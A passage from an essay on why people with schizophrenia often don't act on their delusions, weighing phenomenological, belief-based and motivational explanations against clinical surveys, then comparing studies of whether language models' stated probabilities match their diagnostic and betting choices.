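Their other example concerns insight, a patient's awareness of being ill. Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, recognised that what she said, did and felt would amount to that diagnosis, but thought that people who knew enough would see that she did not have it. Parnas and colleagues conclude that she felt she had access to a deeper layer of reality. But she may only have thought that her doctors were wrong, since a person can have all the signs of one illness and turn out to have another.

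Saks's memoir is better evidence. She wrote that her life began to run on two trains, one carrying her studies, books and family, and the other the frightening workings of her mind. "The struggle was to keep the trains parallel on their tracks", she wrote, and to stop them from colliding. She was aware of both and had to work to keep them apart, which makes her very different from the man who went out for an ice cream.

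Parnas and colleagues trace all this to a disorder of selfhood. Your thoughts normally come to you as your own, so you don't have to work out whose they are. In schizophrenia, they argue, this basic sense of self is unstable, and part of the patient's own mental life begins to feel foreign. He can't question it as he might question something he saw across the street, because it arises in the most intimate part of his experience. Since it also feels as if it comes from elsewhere, he takes it for a breakthrough to another reality. It acquires a definite content, such as a mission or a plot, only later. Milder signs can appear long before psychosis. One patient had doubted as a child that his parents were his biological relatives, and sometimes felt that he was not human.

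Parnas and colleagues use an argument from Descartes to show that such an experience leaves no room for doubt. A man who dreams that he feels warm may be wrong about the heat, but he can't be wrong that he seems to feel it. This argument makes the patient's feeling certain, but not what he concludes from it. Even if the nurses undoubtedly seem menacing to him, it is still an open question whether they have put anything in his food. Parnas and colleagues don't explain how certainty about the feeling becomes certainty about the accusation.

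Nilsson, Nordgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, tested part of the theory on 67 patients with schizophrenia or a related psychosis, none of them acutely ill. They counted disturbances of selfhood with a checklist of 57 main items. The 46 patients with impaired insight averaged 22.4 disturbances, compared with 16.9 for the 21 with good insight. The two groups did not differ significantly in the severity of their psychotic, negative or depressive symptoms, so poor insight was not simply a sign of more severe illness.

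But disturbances of selfhood accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in insight. The same two clinicians conducted all the interviews, so their impression of a patient's selfhood may have influenced how they rated his insight. The study gives the theory modest support on insight, but it doesn't test the theory's account of action, because it didn't measure whether patients kept two realities apart or acted on their delusions.

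### What patients told the interviewers

The interviews by Stephensen and colleagues bear more directly on the question. Staff who knew about the project picked out suitable patients at three psychiatric centres around Copenhagen. Of the 33 patients approached, eight declined, leaving 17 women and eight men with an average age of about 31. All but one had schizophrenia, and the other had schizotypal disorder, a milder condition on the same spectrum. Eight were in hospital and 17 were outpatients.

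Stephensen, a philosopher with clinical training, led the interviews, and the psychiatrist Annick Urfer-Parnas sat in on most of them. Each lasted one to four hours. The conversations were fairly free but had to cover the experience of double reality, how it developed, how true the psychotic reality seemed, and whether patients considered themselves ill. The three researchers then read the transcripts and agreed on the themes.

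Of the 24 patients who described two realities, 18 regarded the second as a deeper or truer layer of reality. One of them thought supernatural beings controlled the world and had arranged everything for her. The other six patients described a private inner world without claiming it put them in touch with anything beyond themselves. For one of these six, it was like a film that kept running during family dinner.

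Most patients had felt this doubleness since childhood or adolescence, and it usually persisted when they got better. One patient could see that having frontal lobes of starlight made no sense, but still felt deep inside that it was so. Another, who used to have the idea of being Jesus, had simply known it, as one knows that gravity exists. None of the 25 patients thought of their condition as an illness like a physical one.

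Patients felt most at ease when they could keep the two realities apart, and in those periods they usually did not act on their psychotic experiences in the shared world. In acute phases the realities collided, and before a hospital admission the psychotic one typically became invasive and hard to control. This matches the clinical impression of Parnas and colleagues that acutely ill patients may act on their delusions. This pattern would also explain how the same person could ignore a delusion for months and then act on it.

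The separation was not always so clear. One patient said the dimensions look so alike that you can never be sure which one you are in.

We can't conclude from these interviews that nearly everyone with schizophrenia lives in two realities. Clinic staff selected the participants, and Stephensen based her interview guide partly on existing literature about double bookkeeping. She and the two colleagues who analysed the answers had already published a theory of double bookkeeping. They had no comparison group, so we don't know how people with other psychoses, or healthy people who daydream a lot, would have answered the same questions.

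The selection of patients matters even more for conclusions about action. Besides acutely ill patients, the researchers excluded patients who were under coercive measures or had been sentenced to treatment by a court, some of whom had probably acted on a delusion. They also relied on patients' memories of what they had done and do not report checking these against other records.

Even so, leading questions probably did not produce descriptions as specific as some of these. One patient said that psychosis was like opening the door to your kitchen and finding a different kitchen there. The interviews are good evidence that some patients experience two realities, but much weaker evidence that this is why they don't act on their delusions.

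### Explaining inaction or redescribing it

Gallagher says his account offers a framework for a causal explanation of delusions, but not the explanation itself. Saying that the man eats his lunch because the poisoning belongs to another reality may only restate that he accuses the nurses of poisoning it and eats it anyway.

Nobody in a theatre audience calls the police about a murder on stage, because they all know it is a play. The comparison with the theatre therefore only explains why a patient stays calm about food he says is poisoned if he, too, knows that nobody has poisoned it. But then he is not making the accusation he seemed to be making.

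Parnas and colleagues would refuse this choice, because they think everyday standards of evidence do not apply to the delusion at all. Stephensen's best illustration is Madeleine, a patient of the French psychiatrist Pierre Janet, who said that a miracle was lifting her off the ground. When Janet pointed out that she was only standing on tiptoe, she told him it was strange to apply measurement to divine matters. When he wanted to weigh her, she called the scale ridiculous, but she also asked whether he could prove that divine powers had not tampered with it. Her first answer puts the miracle beyond measurement. But asking about tampering is an ordinary way to defend a belief against unwelcome evidence, and she had no need to ask if the scale was irrelevant.

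One could ask the man at lunch whether a laboratory would find poison in his food. If the poisoning belongs to a second reality, he should find the question irrelevant. If he says that of course it would, he is talking about the actual food on his plate, and the second reality no longer explains why he eats it.

Researchers could also test whether patients who better separate the two realities act less on their delusions. The patients' accounts of their acute phases suggest that this might be true. But the researchers would have to measure the separation independently of behaviour. A clinician who infers from a patient's calm eating that he lives in two realities can't then use those realities to explain the same behaviour.

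Some patients seem untroubled by holding a delusion alongside ordinary beliefs, even though they don't separate the two. The British psychoanalyst Darian Leader met a man who revealed, after months of lucid conversation about politics and philosophy, that he really lived in a country called Xamara, among gods and wild animals. Leader heard nothing in the man's speech that marked a boundary between the shared world and the private one, and the man saw no conflict between his role in Xamara and his daily chores. Stephensen, who retells the case, prefers to speak of a "rupture within reality" instead of two realities. That description fits this patient better, but it gives up the simplest explanation of why patients don't act on their delusions, which was that a delusion belongs to another reality and so has no influence in this one.

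### Delusions outside schizophrenia

Parnas and colleagues think double bookkeeping is characteristic of the schizophrenia spectrum and contrast it with delusional disorder, so their account doesn't cover all delusions. Gallagher's hypothesis is broader, but his main example, the Capgras delusion, is a problem for their account because it can also follow brain damage. PsyPost describes a man who developed it after a serious head injury in a road accident. If a patient like him lives calmly with a supposed impostor, then either double bookkeeping doesn't require the disorder of selfhood found in schizophrenia, or his calm has a cause other than double bookkeeping.

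Parnas and colleagues could answer that such cases only look similar. The man in the 1979 interview was puzzled by his own story, whereas their patients describe a revelation that they can't doubt. This answer is reasonable, but it means nobody can recognise double bookkeeping from behaviour alone. Clinicians would have to interview a patient at length to find out whether he had it, and there is no published interview with the man who ate the food.

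### Whether the patient still believes the delusion

Stephensen and colleagues say that, to patients, being asked whether their psychotic experience is real makes as little sense as asking someone with toothache whether the pain is real. That is plausible for a vague feeling of menace, but much less so for a plot by the nurses, because a plot either exists or doesn't.

Kraus (2014), in *Karl Jaspers on primary delusional experiences of schizophrenics*, points out that Jaspers separated the primary delusional experience from the judgements a patient bases on it. The experience need not be a belief, but the judgement that the nurses are poisoning the food could be one. Phenomenologists would then be describing the experience, and doxasticists the judgement that arises from it.

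Some of the patients clearly form beliefs about their second reality. One had seen and heard things for 17 years. This patient had read the psychiatric explanations, thought they explained nothing, and concluded that the voices and visions came from an astral dimension because nothing else made sense of them. The conclusion is strange, but the patient reached it in an ordinary way, by looking for the best explanation. Gallagher also relies on the idea of belief when he describes the basic problem in schizophrenia as a failure to "suspend belief" in the delusional reality.

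The interviews fit Currie's view less well. The 18 patients who thought they were in contact with a truer reality did not describe it as something they were making up. The six with a private inner world came closer to imagining, and one of them called it a daydream that could feel true but lacked the quality of a table. But this patient knew it was a daydream, and so did not mistake imagining for belief.

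A doxasticist could accept nearly everything the patients said and revise only the account of what the man at lunch believes. Perhaps he believes that the nurses are poisoning him in another dimension, which would give him no reason to refuse his food in this one. Phenomenologists would object that this treats a change in his whole experience as another odd belief. But they agree that he doesn't think there is poison on his plate in the way a healthy person might.

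## How often people act on delusions, and what predicts it

For most of the twentieth century, psychiatrists repeated Bleuler's view that patients rarely act on their delusions. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, found this claim in several textbooks but almost no data to support it. Their own survey produced the 77 per cent figure that Porcher cites against the argument from action guidance.

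### Where the 77 per cent comes from

For seven months the team checked every acute admission to the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley hospitals in London, and later to Dulwich Hospital as well. They looked for adults with a psychosis and at least one delusion that did not simply match their mood. Of the 98 who qualified, 15 refused or had thinking too confused for an interview, which left 83. The interviews took place about ten days after admission and covered the previous month. Each patient chose the delusion that mattered most, called the principal belief, and said whether it had made them do or stop doing certain things. Nobody checked whether the patients had done what they described.

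Sixty per cent reported at least one such action, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as half, and 20 per cent reported three or more. About a third had tried to stop whatever they thought was happening, and 18 per cent had hit someone. Many had given something up, most often seeing friends (36 per cent). Fifteen patients said the belief had stopped them from eating or drinking something, as one would expect it to do for the man at lunch. But the paper does not report how many patients thought their food was poisoned, so we cannot tell whether refusing it or eating it was more common.

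The team also found informants, mostly close relatives, for 59 of the patients and asked them what the patient had done in the month before admission. Three psychiatrists and a psychologist independently judged whether this behaviour was unrelated, probably related or definitely related to the patient's delusions, and the majority decided. The table shows how much the result depends on the measure.

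| Source of the judgement | What counted as acting | Patients who acted |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Anything done or avoided because of the principal belief | 60% of 83 |
| The panel | Definite action on the principal belief | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| The panel | Definite or probable action on the principal belief | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| The panel | Definite action on any delusion | 26 of 59 (44%) |
| The panel | Definite or probable action on any delusion | 45 of 59 (76%, printed as 77%) |

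The well-known figure of 77 per cent is real, but it comes from the most generous measure and from only 59 patients. Wessely and colleagues thought it "unknowable" whether a delusion had caused an action, and asked the panel only whether the two were congruent, so the figure doesn't quite show that 77 per cent acted *on* their delusions. When a patient has several delusions and a month of strange behaviour, the panel has many chances to find a match. Showing the panel one patient's delusions alongside another patient's behaviour could help estimate how many matches are accidental, but the study didn't do this.

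The method could also miss actions. One man wore a green tie because he believed the IRA was watching him and the tie would protect him. An observer who did not know about this belief would not have recognised that he was acting on it. Another patient's main belief was that thoughts entered his mind "from spaces in the air". The panel could not say what acting on that would look like, so he counted as not having acted. For reasons like these, Wessely and colleagues suspected that even their high figure was too low.

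A more serious difficulty is that patients and informants disagreed about who had acted. A woman of 22 believed that people were using occult powers to harm her, and denied doing anything about it. Her parents reported that she had assaulted them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and gone to the police to complain about her parents' diabolic powers. A clinician who heard only her account might have recorded that she did not act on her delusion. A woman of 30 who thought her neighbours were impostors said she had asked them who they really were and visited other areas to look for somewhere to live. Her sister had noticed neither. Neither source can replace the other, because patients know their own reasons and relatives see only some of the behaviour. A factor that predicts action in one source's reports may not predict it in the other's.

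### Rare acts by many people

Bleuler claimed that acts were rare relative to the number and duration of the delusions, whereas the survey counted people who had acted at least once in a month, so Bleuler's claim and the survey's result can both be true. Suppose every patient has a 5 per cent chance of acting on a delusion on any given day, independent of other days. The chance of going 30 days without acting is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. About 79 per cent of patients would therefore act on a delusion at least once in the month, even though on a typical day 95 per cent would not act on one.

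People act on delusions in some ways much more often than in others. Someone who stops seeing friends because of a delusion may act on it every day, while an assault may happen once in ten years. A doctor on a ward might rarely see patients act on their delusions, even if most of them had done so in the past month.

If the second premise of the argument from action guidance means that delusions never guide action, the survey makes it very hard to defend. If it means that a delusion usually doesn't affect what a person is doing at a given moment, it is consistent with the survey, but ordinary beliefs would fail the same test. A person's belief that smoke is a sign of fire doesn't affect most of what they do in a day. It would be more useful to compare occasions when the belief is relevant, but the survey did not count those.

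### Who gets into the samples

People often enter hospital because of something they have done, so a sample taken at admission will almost certainly contain a higher proportion of people who act on their delusions than there is among deluded people generally. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people with delusions act on them in a given month. If 10 per cent of those who act go into hospital, and only 2 per cent of the others do, the hospital will admit 20 people who acted and 16 who did not. Of those admitted, 56 per cent will have acted on their delusions, compared with 20 per cent of the whole group.

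Case reports of violence are also a poor guide to how often patients act on delusions. *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes* (Förstl, Almeida and colleagues, 1991) collected 260 published cases in which patients misidentified people or places, 174 of them with the Capgras delusion. Forty-six patients, or 18 per cent, had reportedly been violent. Philosophers cite this as evidence that such delusions lead to action, but journals are much more likely to publish a case in which a patient attacks a supposed impostor than one in which the patient goes on living peacefully with them. The figure also includes violence that the delusion may not have prompted, and it leaves out nonviolent actions. The other 82 per cent may have acted on their delusions by moving out or searching for the missing relative.

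Anecdotes about double bookkeeping overrepresent patients who don't act on their delusions. A patient who thinks the nurses are poisoning his food and refuses it is behaving as expected, so his case is less likely to be published than that of a patient who eats it gladly. Clinicians also see patients mostly in hospital, where medication, locked doors and staff leave fewer opportunities to act, and they may never learn what a patient did at home. Wessely and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists overlooked delusional action because they focused mostly on violence and disruption. In the Wessely survey, patients who acted on their delusions were no more likely to have been violent, according to the informants, than those who did not.

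So we can't tell how a typical person with a delusion behaves from the 77 per cent figure or the stories from the wards. The interview study of patients who described two realities doesn't show this either, because it left out acutely ill patients.

### Which delusions people act on

In the London survey, the panel judged that patients had acted on persecutory principal beliefs significantly more often than on others. This is unsurprising, since believing you are under threat calls for a response and many other delusions do not. Patients with grandiose delusions were less likely than other patients to act on any delusion. Bleuler's best-known examples of inaction were patients who believed they were kings, popes or generals, so he may have drawn his general rule partly from patients who were less likely to act. But the survey cannot show that people seldom act on grandiose delusions in particular,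 because this finding covered action on any delusion.

Other findings were less consistent. Patients who expected a catastrophe described more aggressive acts than other patients, but the panel judged that they acted on their delusions less. Wessely and colleagues could not explain this and said it might be due to chance.

In a companion paper, *Acting on delusions. II*, Buchanan, Reed and colleagues (1993) looked for features of delusions that go with acting on them, in 79 patients admitted to a general psychiatric ward. Patients who acted were more likely to know of evidence for the belief, to have looked for more, and to feel sad, frightened or anxious because of it. This is what we would expect if delusions work as beliefs, at least in these patients. But those who acted also tended to become less convinced when someone challenged the delusion, which doesn't fit the assumption that patients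 act most on the delusions they hold most rigidly. Perhaps a delusion that is open to evidence is also more closely connected with the rest of a person's life. That would fit the phenomenological psychiatrists' view that a delusion belonging to another reality is immune to both evidence and practical demands. The study can't show whether seeking evidence leads people to act or acting leads them to notice evidence.

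Many actions based on persecutory delusions are precautions. In *Acting on persecutory delusions*, Freeman, Garety and colleagues (2007) studied safety behaviours, which are things people do to reduce a perceived threat. Of 100 patients with persecutory delusions, 96 had used them in the last month. That rate is much higher than in the London survey, partly because every patient felt under threat and partly because the measure included avoidance, such as staying indoors because of a supposed plot, which may look like inaction.

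Patients who were more distressed used more safety behaviours. The motivational explanation suggests that patients with more negative symptoms, such as loss of drive and flat emotion, might use fewer, but they did not use noticeably fewer. The test isn't decisive, because a frightened patient who stays at home can look withdrawn, which would hide a real effect of lost motivation. Avoidance also takes little effort, so patients may keep avoiding things even when they lack the motivation to write letters. But this second point doesn't explain the man at lunch, since leaving a plate alone takes little effort too.

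In *Acting on delusion and delusional inconsequentiality* (2021), Poupart, Gozé and colleagues draw a different lesson from three decades of such research. They call patients' tendency not to act on their delusions "delusional inconsequentiality". They conclude from studies of violence and safety-seeking that these acts are motivated by an outburst of anger or fear, not by the content of the delusion. They think this indirectly supports Bleuler and Jaspers.

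That conclusion goes too far. A person runs from a lion because he is afraid, and he is afraid because he believes there is a lion. Beliefs often produce action through fear, so finding fear does not show that the belief played no part in the action. It is more useful to ask whether patients' actions fit the threat they describe. The young woman who reported her parents' diabolic powers to the police was probably terrified, but terror alone would not explain why she reported them in particular. Emotion without a belief might explain why someone breaks a window, but it much less easily explains why he avoids one particular shop.

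Behaviour that looks delusional can also have little to do with a delusion. *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* (2023) compared 34 patients who acted on their delusions with 22 who did not. Those who acted were more likely to have damaged property (24 per cent against none) or dressed unusually (29 per cent against 5). But 65 per cent of them had changed their eating or drinking habits or refused food, as had 55 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Refusing food is therefore weak evidence of a delusion about food unless someone asks the patient why he refused it.

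### Delusional disorder, schizophrenia and the water supply

Averages over all deluded patients may hide a difference between illnesses. Parnas and colleagues think the two people who believed their tap water was toxic had different kinds of delusion. The woman with delusional disorder, who petitioned the authorities, was worried about the shared world, where a technician can test the water. The man with schizophrenia, who kept his water in containers, had a delusion with no such connection to public facts.

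But a survey like the London one would have counted both patients as acting on their delusions, because its questions covered any attempt at self-protection. A simple count would not show that she tried to get others to fix the problem, while he dealt with it privately.

Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues reviewed the classical literature on delusional disorder and found double bookkeeping in only one of 46 cases. The theme of the delusion does not explain this, because Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist who separated delusional disorder from schizophrenia, saw delusions of poisoned food in both. When pressed, patients with delusional disorder would give up minor parts of their delusion to protect its core.

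This evidence is somewhat circular. The early psychiatrists chose their cases to illustrate an illness they defined partly by its coherence and its plausible delusions, so they might have left out a patient who ignored his own delusion. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues also argue that the one exception, a patient of Ernst Kretschmer's, would probably receive a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis today. They may be right, but if clinicians reclassify the exceptions, the rule becomes true by definition.

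Even if the contrast is real, it does not favour the second-reality view over the motivational explanation. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues cite studies in which patients with delusional disorder had milder negative symptoms than patients with schizophrenia and held their delusions with more conviction. Either difference could make them more likely to act. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare patients with delusional disorder to patients with schizophrenia who had as much drive and conviction. If the patients with schizophrenia still acted less, that would be evidence against the motivational explanation.

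According to Parnas and colleagues, double bookkeeping is clearest in stable patients and in those at the beginning of their illness, whereas acutely ill patients may act on their delusions. This would help reconcile the London survey, which asked about the weeks before an admission, with Bleuler's memories of people who had lived in asylums for decades. But an acutely ill patient is also likely to be more frightened and more convinced, and either could lead him to act even if he still experienced the delusion and everyday life as separate realities. Parnas and colleagues offer the difference between phases as a clinical observation and give no figures for how often the same patient acts in each.

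### Feeling something and acting on it

Heerey and Gold (2007), in *Patients with schizophrenia demonstrate dissociation between affective experience and motivated behavior*, provide some experimental support for the motivational explanation. According to Gold, Waltz and colleagues (2008), in *Reward Processing in Schizophrenia*, 41 patients and 31 healthy people rated how pleasant and how arousing they found 42 slides of emotional pictures, and the two groups gave very similar ratings. Participants could also act on their preferences. In one condition they could lengthen or shorten their view of the picture in front of them. In the other they could change their chances of seeing a picture again, which required them to rely on a mental representation of it.

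Patients' behavior matched their ratings less closely than healthy people's did. Patients liked and disliked roughly the same pictures, but put less effort into seeing the ones they liked or avoiding the ones they disliked. Heerey and Gold reported that this gap was larger when the picture was no longer there. However, *Cognition-Emotion Dysinteraction in Schizophrenia* points out that the difference between the conditions with and without the picture was not significantly greater in patients than in healthy people. It is safer to conclude that patients had trouble turning feelings into action whether or not the picture was present.

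Later research has also made the first half of the finding less certain. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (2026) rejects the stronger claim that pleasure in the moment is fully intact in schizophrenia, citing a pooled analysis of brain-imaging studies that found reduced activity even as patients received rewards. It describes the main problem as difficulty forming a sense of what a goal is worth, keeping that value in mind and using it to guide action.

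This fits a patient who resents his persecutors but never gets round to writing to the police. It fits the poisoned lunch less well. The food is in front of the patient but the harm is still to come, so he might fail to act because he can only imagine the danger. But if he were like the patients in the experiment, who had the feelings and did not act on them, he would be afraid and eat anyway. The man whom Parnas and colleagues describe ate gladly, so he seems not to have been afraid. The experiment also used pictures, not threats to anyone's life, and did not test whether people act on delusions.

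### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

If lost motivation explains inaction, a patient should act on his delusion less when his avolition is worse, and he should neglect his ordinary projects about as much. Researchers could test this by following patients for several months and comparing tasks that need similar effort, such as writing to the council about a broken window and writing to the police about a plot. If a patient did neither, that would support the motivational explanation. It would count against the explanation if he wrote regularly to the council but never to the police, even though he thought the police would help.

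Counting acts that go against the delusion would be a stronger test, but these surveys recorded only what the delusion had led people to do or give up. A patient who refused breakfast because he believed it was poisoned, then enjoyed lunch the same day, would count as having acted on his delusion. To find such cases, researchers would have to list in advance what each delusion gives the patient strong reason to avoid, then record how often he does it when he has an easy alternative.

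If the motivational explanation is right, these contrary acts should be rare when avoiding them takes little effort. If they were common in energetic patients, something other than a loss of motivation would have to explain them. Asking patients how convinced and afraid they were at the time would narrow the possibilities further. If a patient who says his food is poisoned becomes less convinced just before he eats, he is moving in and out of belief. If he stays convinced and is afraid, he has trouble acting on his feelings. If he stays convinced but is calm, he may expect the poison not to harm him, or he may be treating the delusion as something other than an ordinary claim about his food, as the anti-doxasticists and phenomenologists suppose.

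The sample would need to include people living at home as well as patients on wards, and researchers would have to choose people who have a delusion, whether or not they had acted on it. A smaller study would be easier to start with. Hospital staff already notice who eats, so for every patient who says the food is poisoned, they could record how much of each meal he eats, whether he seems afraid, and what he says when asked why he is eating it.

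## Testing whether a language model's stated beliefs match its choices

Researchers could compare what the man at lunch says about poison with what he eats only about three times a day, and asking him about it might make him less willing to eat. Language models are much easier to test. Researchers can ask a model about thousands of cases, and they can ask for its belief in one conversation and its choice in another so that neither answer affects the other. But as with patients, we don't know what models want, or whether they want anything at all.

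### Leaving the model's preferences open

Doxasticists could explain why the man ate the meal by saying that he no longer minded dying. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out in a blog post that an explanation like this is always available, because any behaviour looks rational if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the person or model behind it. Experimenters who study people can usually assume that their participants want more money, but that assumption is hard to justify for a model.

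In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume for the sake of argument that the probability a model states is what it believes. They then ask whether any stable preferences could explain its choices, given that belief.

Suppose a model has to decide whether to diagnose a patient as ill. Missing an illness does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and the model assigns probability p to the illness. Diagnosing the patient as ill has the lower expected harm when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + M). If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose every patient whose probability of illness is above 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The threshold depends on how the model weighs the two mistakes, but there should be one. No fixed values of M and F could lead a model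 to diagnose patients at 20 and 60 per cent but not those at 40.

Yamin and colleagues don't expect perfect consistency. In their framework, the model chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(θ | x) u(a, θ) + ε(a),

where x is the description of the patient and θ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The sum runs over both possibilities, u is how good the action is in each, and ε is a random disturbance unrelated to the patient. The disturbance allows for occasional lapses. The framework also allows a model to give some probabilities more weight than they deserve, as people often do when they take risks.

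### What the stated probability must do

If the stated probability really is the belief behind the choices, it has to meet two conditions, which I will call sufficiency and monotonicity.

Sufficiency means that the statement contains all the information about the outcome that the choice reveals. Among patients to whom the model gives the same probability, it should be no more likely to diagnose those who turn out to be ill than those who turn out to be healthy. In symbols, with p as the stated probability,

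Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

Someone who already knows what probability the model stated should therefore learn nothing more about its choice from the patient's true condition.

Monotonicity means that choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. The difference in expected value between two actions, a₁ and a₂, is

p[u(a₁, 1) − u(a₂, 1)] + (1 − p)[u(a₁, 0) − u(a₂, 0)].

Whatever the preferences are, this is a straight line in p, so it can't rise and then fall. Among the cases where the model takes one of these two actions, the share in which it takes a₁ must not rise and then fall either.

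With three or more actions, comparing them in pairs requires the further assumption that an extra option doesn't change the relative odds of the other two. A revised version of the paper avoids this assumption. It gives each action a number, d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average of these numbers over the model's choices, Σ Pr(a | p) d(a), must never fall as p rises. The researchers don't need to know the numbers, because a computer can search for any set that meets this condition and isn't all one value. If it finds none, no preferences can reconcile the choices with the stated probabilities.

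### Two hundred patients at 30 per cent

An invented example shows what it means to fail sufficiency. A model assigns each of 200 patients a 30 per cent probability of illness. Sixty of them turn out to be ill, so the stated probability exactly matches the actual rate. In separate conversations, the model decides whether to diagnose the illness in each patient.

| | Turned out ill | Turned out healthy | Total |
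|---|---|---|---|
| Model diagnosed the illness | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model did not diagnose it | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Of the patients the model diagnosed, 80 per cent were ill, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. If it had picked 50 patients at random, about 15 of them would have been ill. Its choices therefore carry information that its statements left out. It would be like a man who says that every meal on the ward is equally likely to be poisoned but mostly refuses the ones that are. Fear of missing an illness can't explain this, since a model that thought all 200 patients equally likely to be ill would have the same reason to diagnose each of them.

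Smaller differences can have more ordinary explanations. If "30 per cent" stands for any estimate between 25 and 35, and those estimates are accurate, rounding could produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points between the two groups, but not one of 67. The model's preferences might also vary with the patient. Suppose it diagnoses older people more readily because a missed illness is more dangerous for them, and it also underestimates their risk. Then the patients it diagnoses will be ill more often than those it doesn't, even though its stated estimates reflect all the information it has about them.

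### Results from four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues used four tasks. Two, about heart disease and diabetes, were based on real health data, and two, about fever and colic, were based on statistical models that a pediatrician had built. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, counting GPT-5's high and minimal reasoning settings as two models. For each task, they used 200 patient descriptions and repeated the questions five times. In one conversation, the model gave a probability. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and which one it would make if it had to. If it said it could not decide, the researchers counted this as a third action, deferring.

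All 16 model-task pairings failed sufficiency. To estimate how much information the statements left out, the researchers trained a program to predict each choice from the stated probability, then gave it the true outcome as well. The table shows the percentage by which adding the outcome reduced the program's prediction error, which should be zero under sufficiency.

| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
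|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Colic | 11.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 4.7 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 did better with more reasoning in every task, and at the high setting the discrepancy was below 5 per cent in three of the four. These figures do not give a simple ranking of the models, because the researchers' two measures can disagree. On colic, the outcome hardly helped to predict Llama's choices, but Llama's failure was the largest of all 16 pairings on the other measure, which directly estimates the leftover information.

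Correcting the stated probabilities for systematic over- or underestimation did not help. We should expect this, because such a correction gives every patient with a stated probability of 30 per cent the same new probability. It can change a group's probability or merge groups, but it can't separate the ill from the healthy within a group.

Yamin and colleagues also gave the program the patient's description, to check whether preferences that vary with the patient could explain the failures. The true outcome still significantly improved the program's predictions in 12 of the 16 pairings. They interpret this as inconsistency that the context doesn't explain, but I am not convinced. The model never saw the outcome, so any link between its choice and the outcome must come from the description. A program that used the description perfectly would gain nothing from the outcome, so the improvement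 may only mean that this program used the description imperfectly.

The models did much better on monotonicity. On the general test in the revised paper, nine pairings clearly passed, one clearly failed, and six were unclear. The earlier version, which compared actions in pairs, found no significant reversals for GPT-5 with high reasoning in any task. Most of the reversals it found involved deferring. The main exception was Llama on diabetes, where its choices between yes and no moved significantly the wrong way in half of the comparisons between lower and higher probabilities.

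So when these models state a higher probability of illness, they are usually readier to diagnose it, even though the number leaves something out. The man at lunch seems different, because his accusation has no visible effect on what he eats.

Yamin and colleagues describe their work as a practical version of the "use" criterion in the account of belief in language models by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein. The team's tests can rule out that a model uses its stated probability to choose, but they can't confirm that it does, because they examine only the model's answers and not how it produces them.

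### Bets against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap in an earlier study, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models how likely each event was. They recorded both the probability the model wrote down and how strongly it favoured "true" over "false" as its next word. They then showed the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet.

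A bettor should bet on an event if they think it more likely than the market does, and against it if they think it less likely. The size of the bet depends on the bettor's goal, which the prompt specified so that the researchers did not have to guess it. In one version, the model was told to maximise the logarithm of its money, a goal that favours caution. The best stake on "yes" is then (p − m) ÷ (1 − m) of the capital, where p is the bettor's probability and m is the market's. If p is 55.4 per cent and m is 45.4 per cent, the best stake is $18.30.

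No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the experiment. The GPT models' bets often matched less than half the time, which is worse than chance. But the bets were not random, because each model mostly chose the same side whether the goal was to maximise money or its logarithm, with a correlation of about 85 to 90 per cent. Something fairly stable other than the measured beliefs influenced the bets.

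When Pal and colleagues offered the models bets on a fair coin at market probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent, every model except Gemma chose the right side each time. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount. The stronger models therefore probably understood the betting task.

It is less clear that the models were betting against what they believed at the time. The betting prompt told them to form their own estimate first, and by then they had seen the market's probability, which they had not seen when they stated their beliefs. A model could sensibly move its estimate towards the market's, but this would only make its bet smaller, not reverse it, unless the new estimate went past the market's. Random variation between the model's two estimates could also reverse a bet, especially when both were close to the market's probability. But it could not push the rate of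 matching bets below half, so the GPT results need another explanation, possibly the wording of the prompt. The sample prompt in the paper shows only a bet on "yes", and a model that imitated it would often bet against its own belief that an event was unlikely.

The result also depends on what counts as the model's belief. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they stuck to them. A consistent model should defend the answers it is most confident in, which would give it a score of 1. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 was fairly consistent, scoring 0.64, when the researchers measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer in 100 attempts. When they measured confidence by its preference between "true" and "false", it scored −0.89, meaning that it tended to abandon the answers it was surest of.

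### Sixteen answers and one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated every answer as imperfect evidence of an underlying degree of belief. They asked nine models for 16 answers about each case: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. There were 500 cases each for screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is secretly a werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

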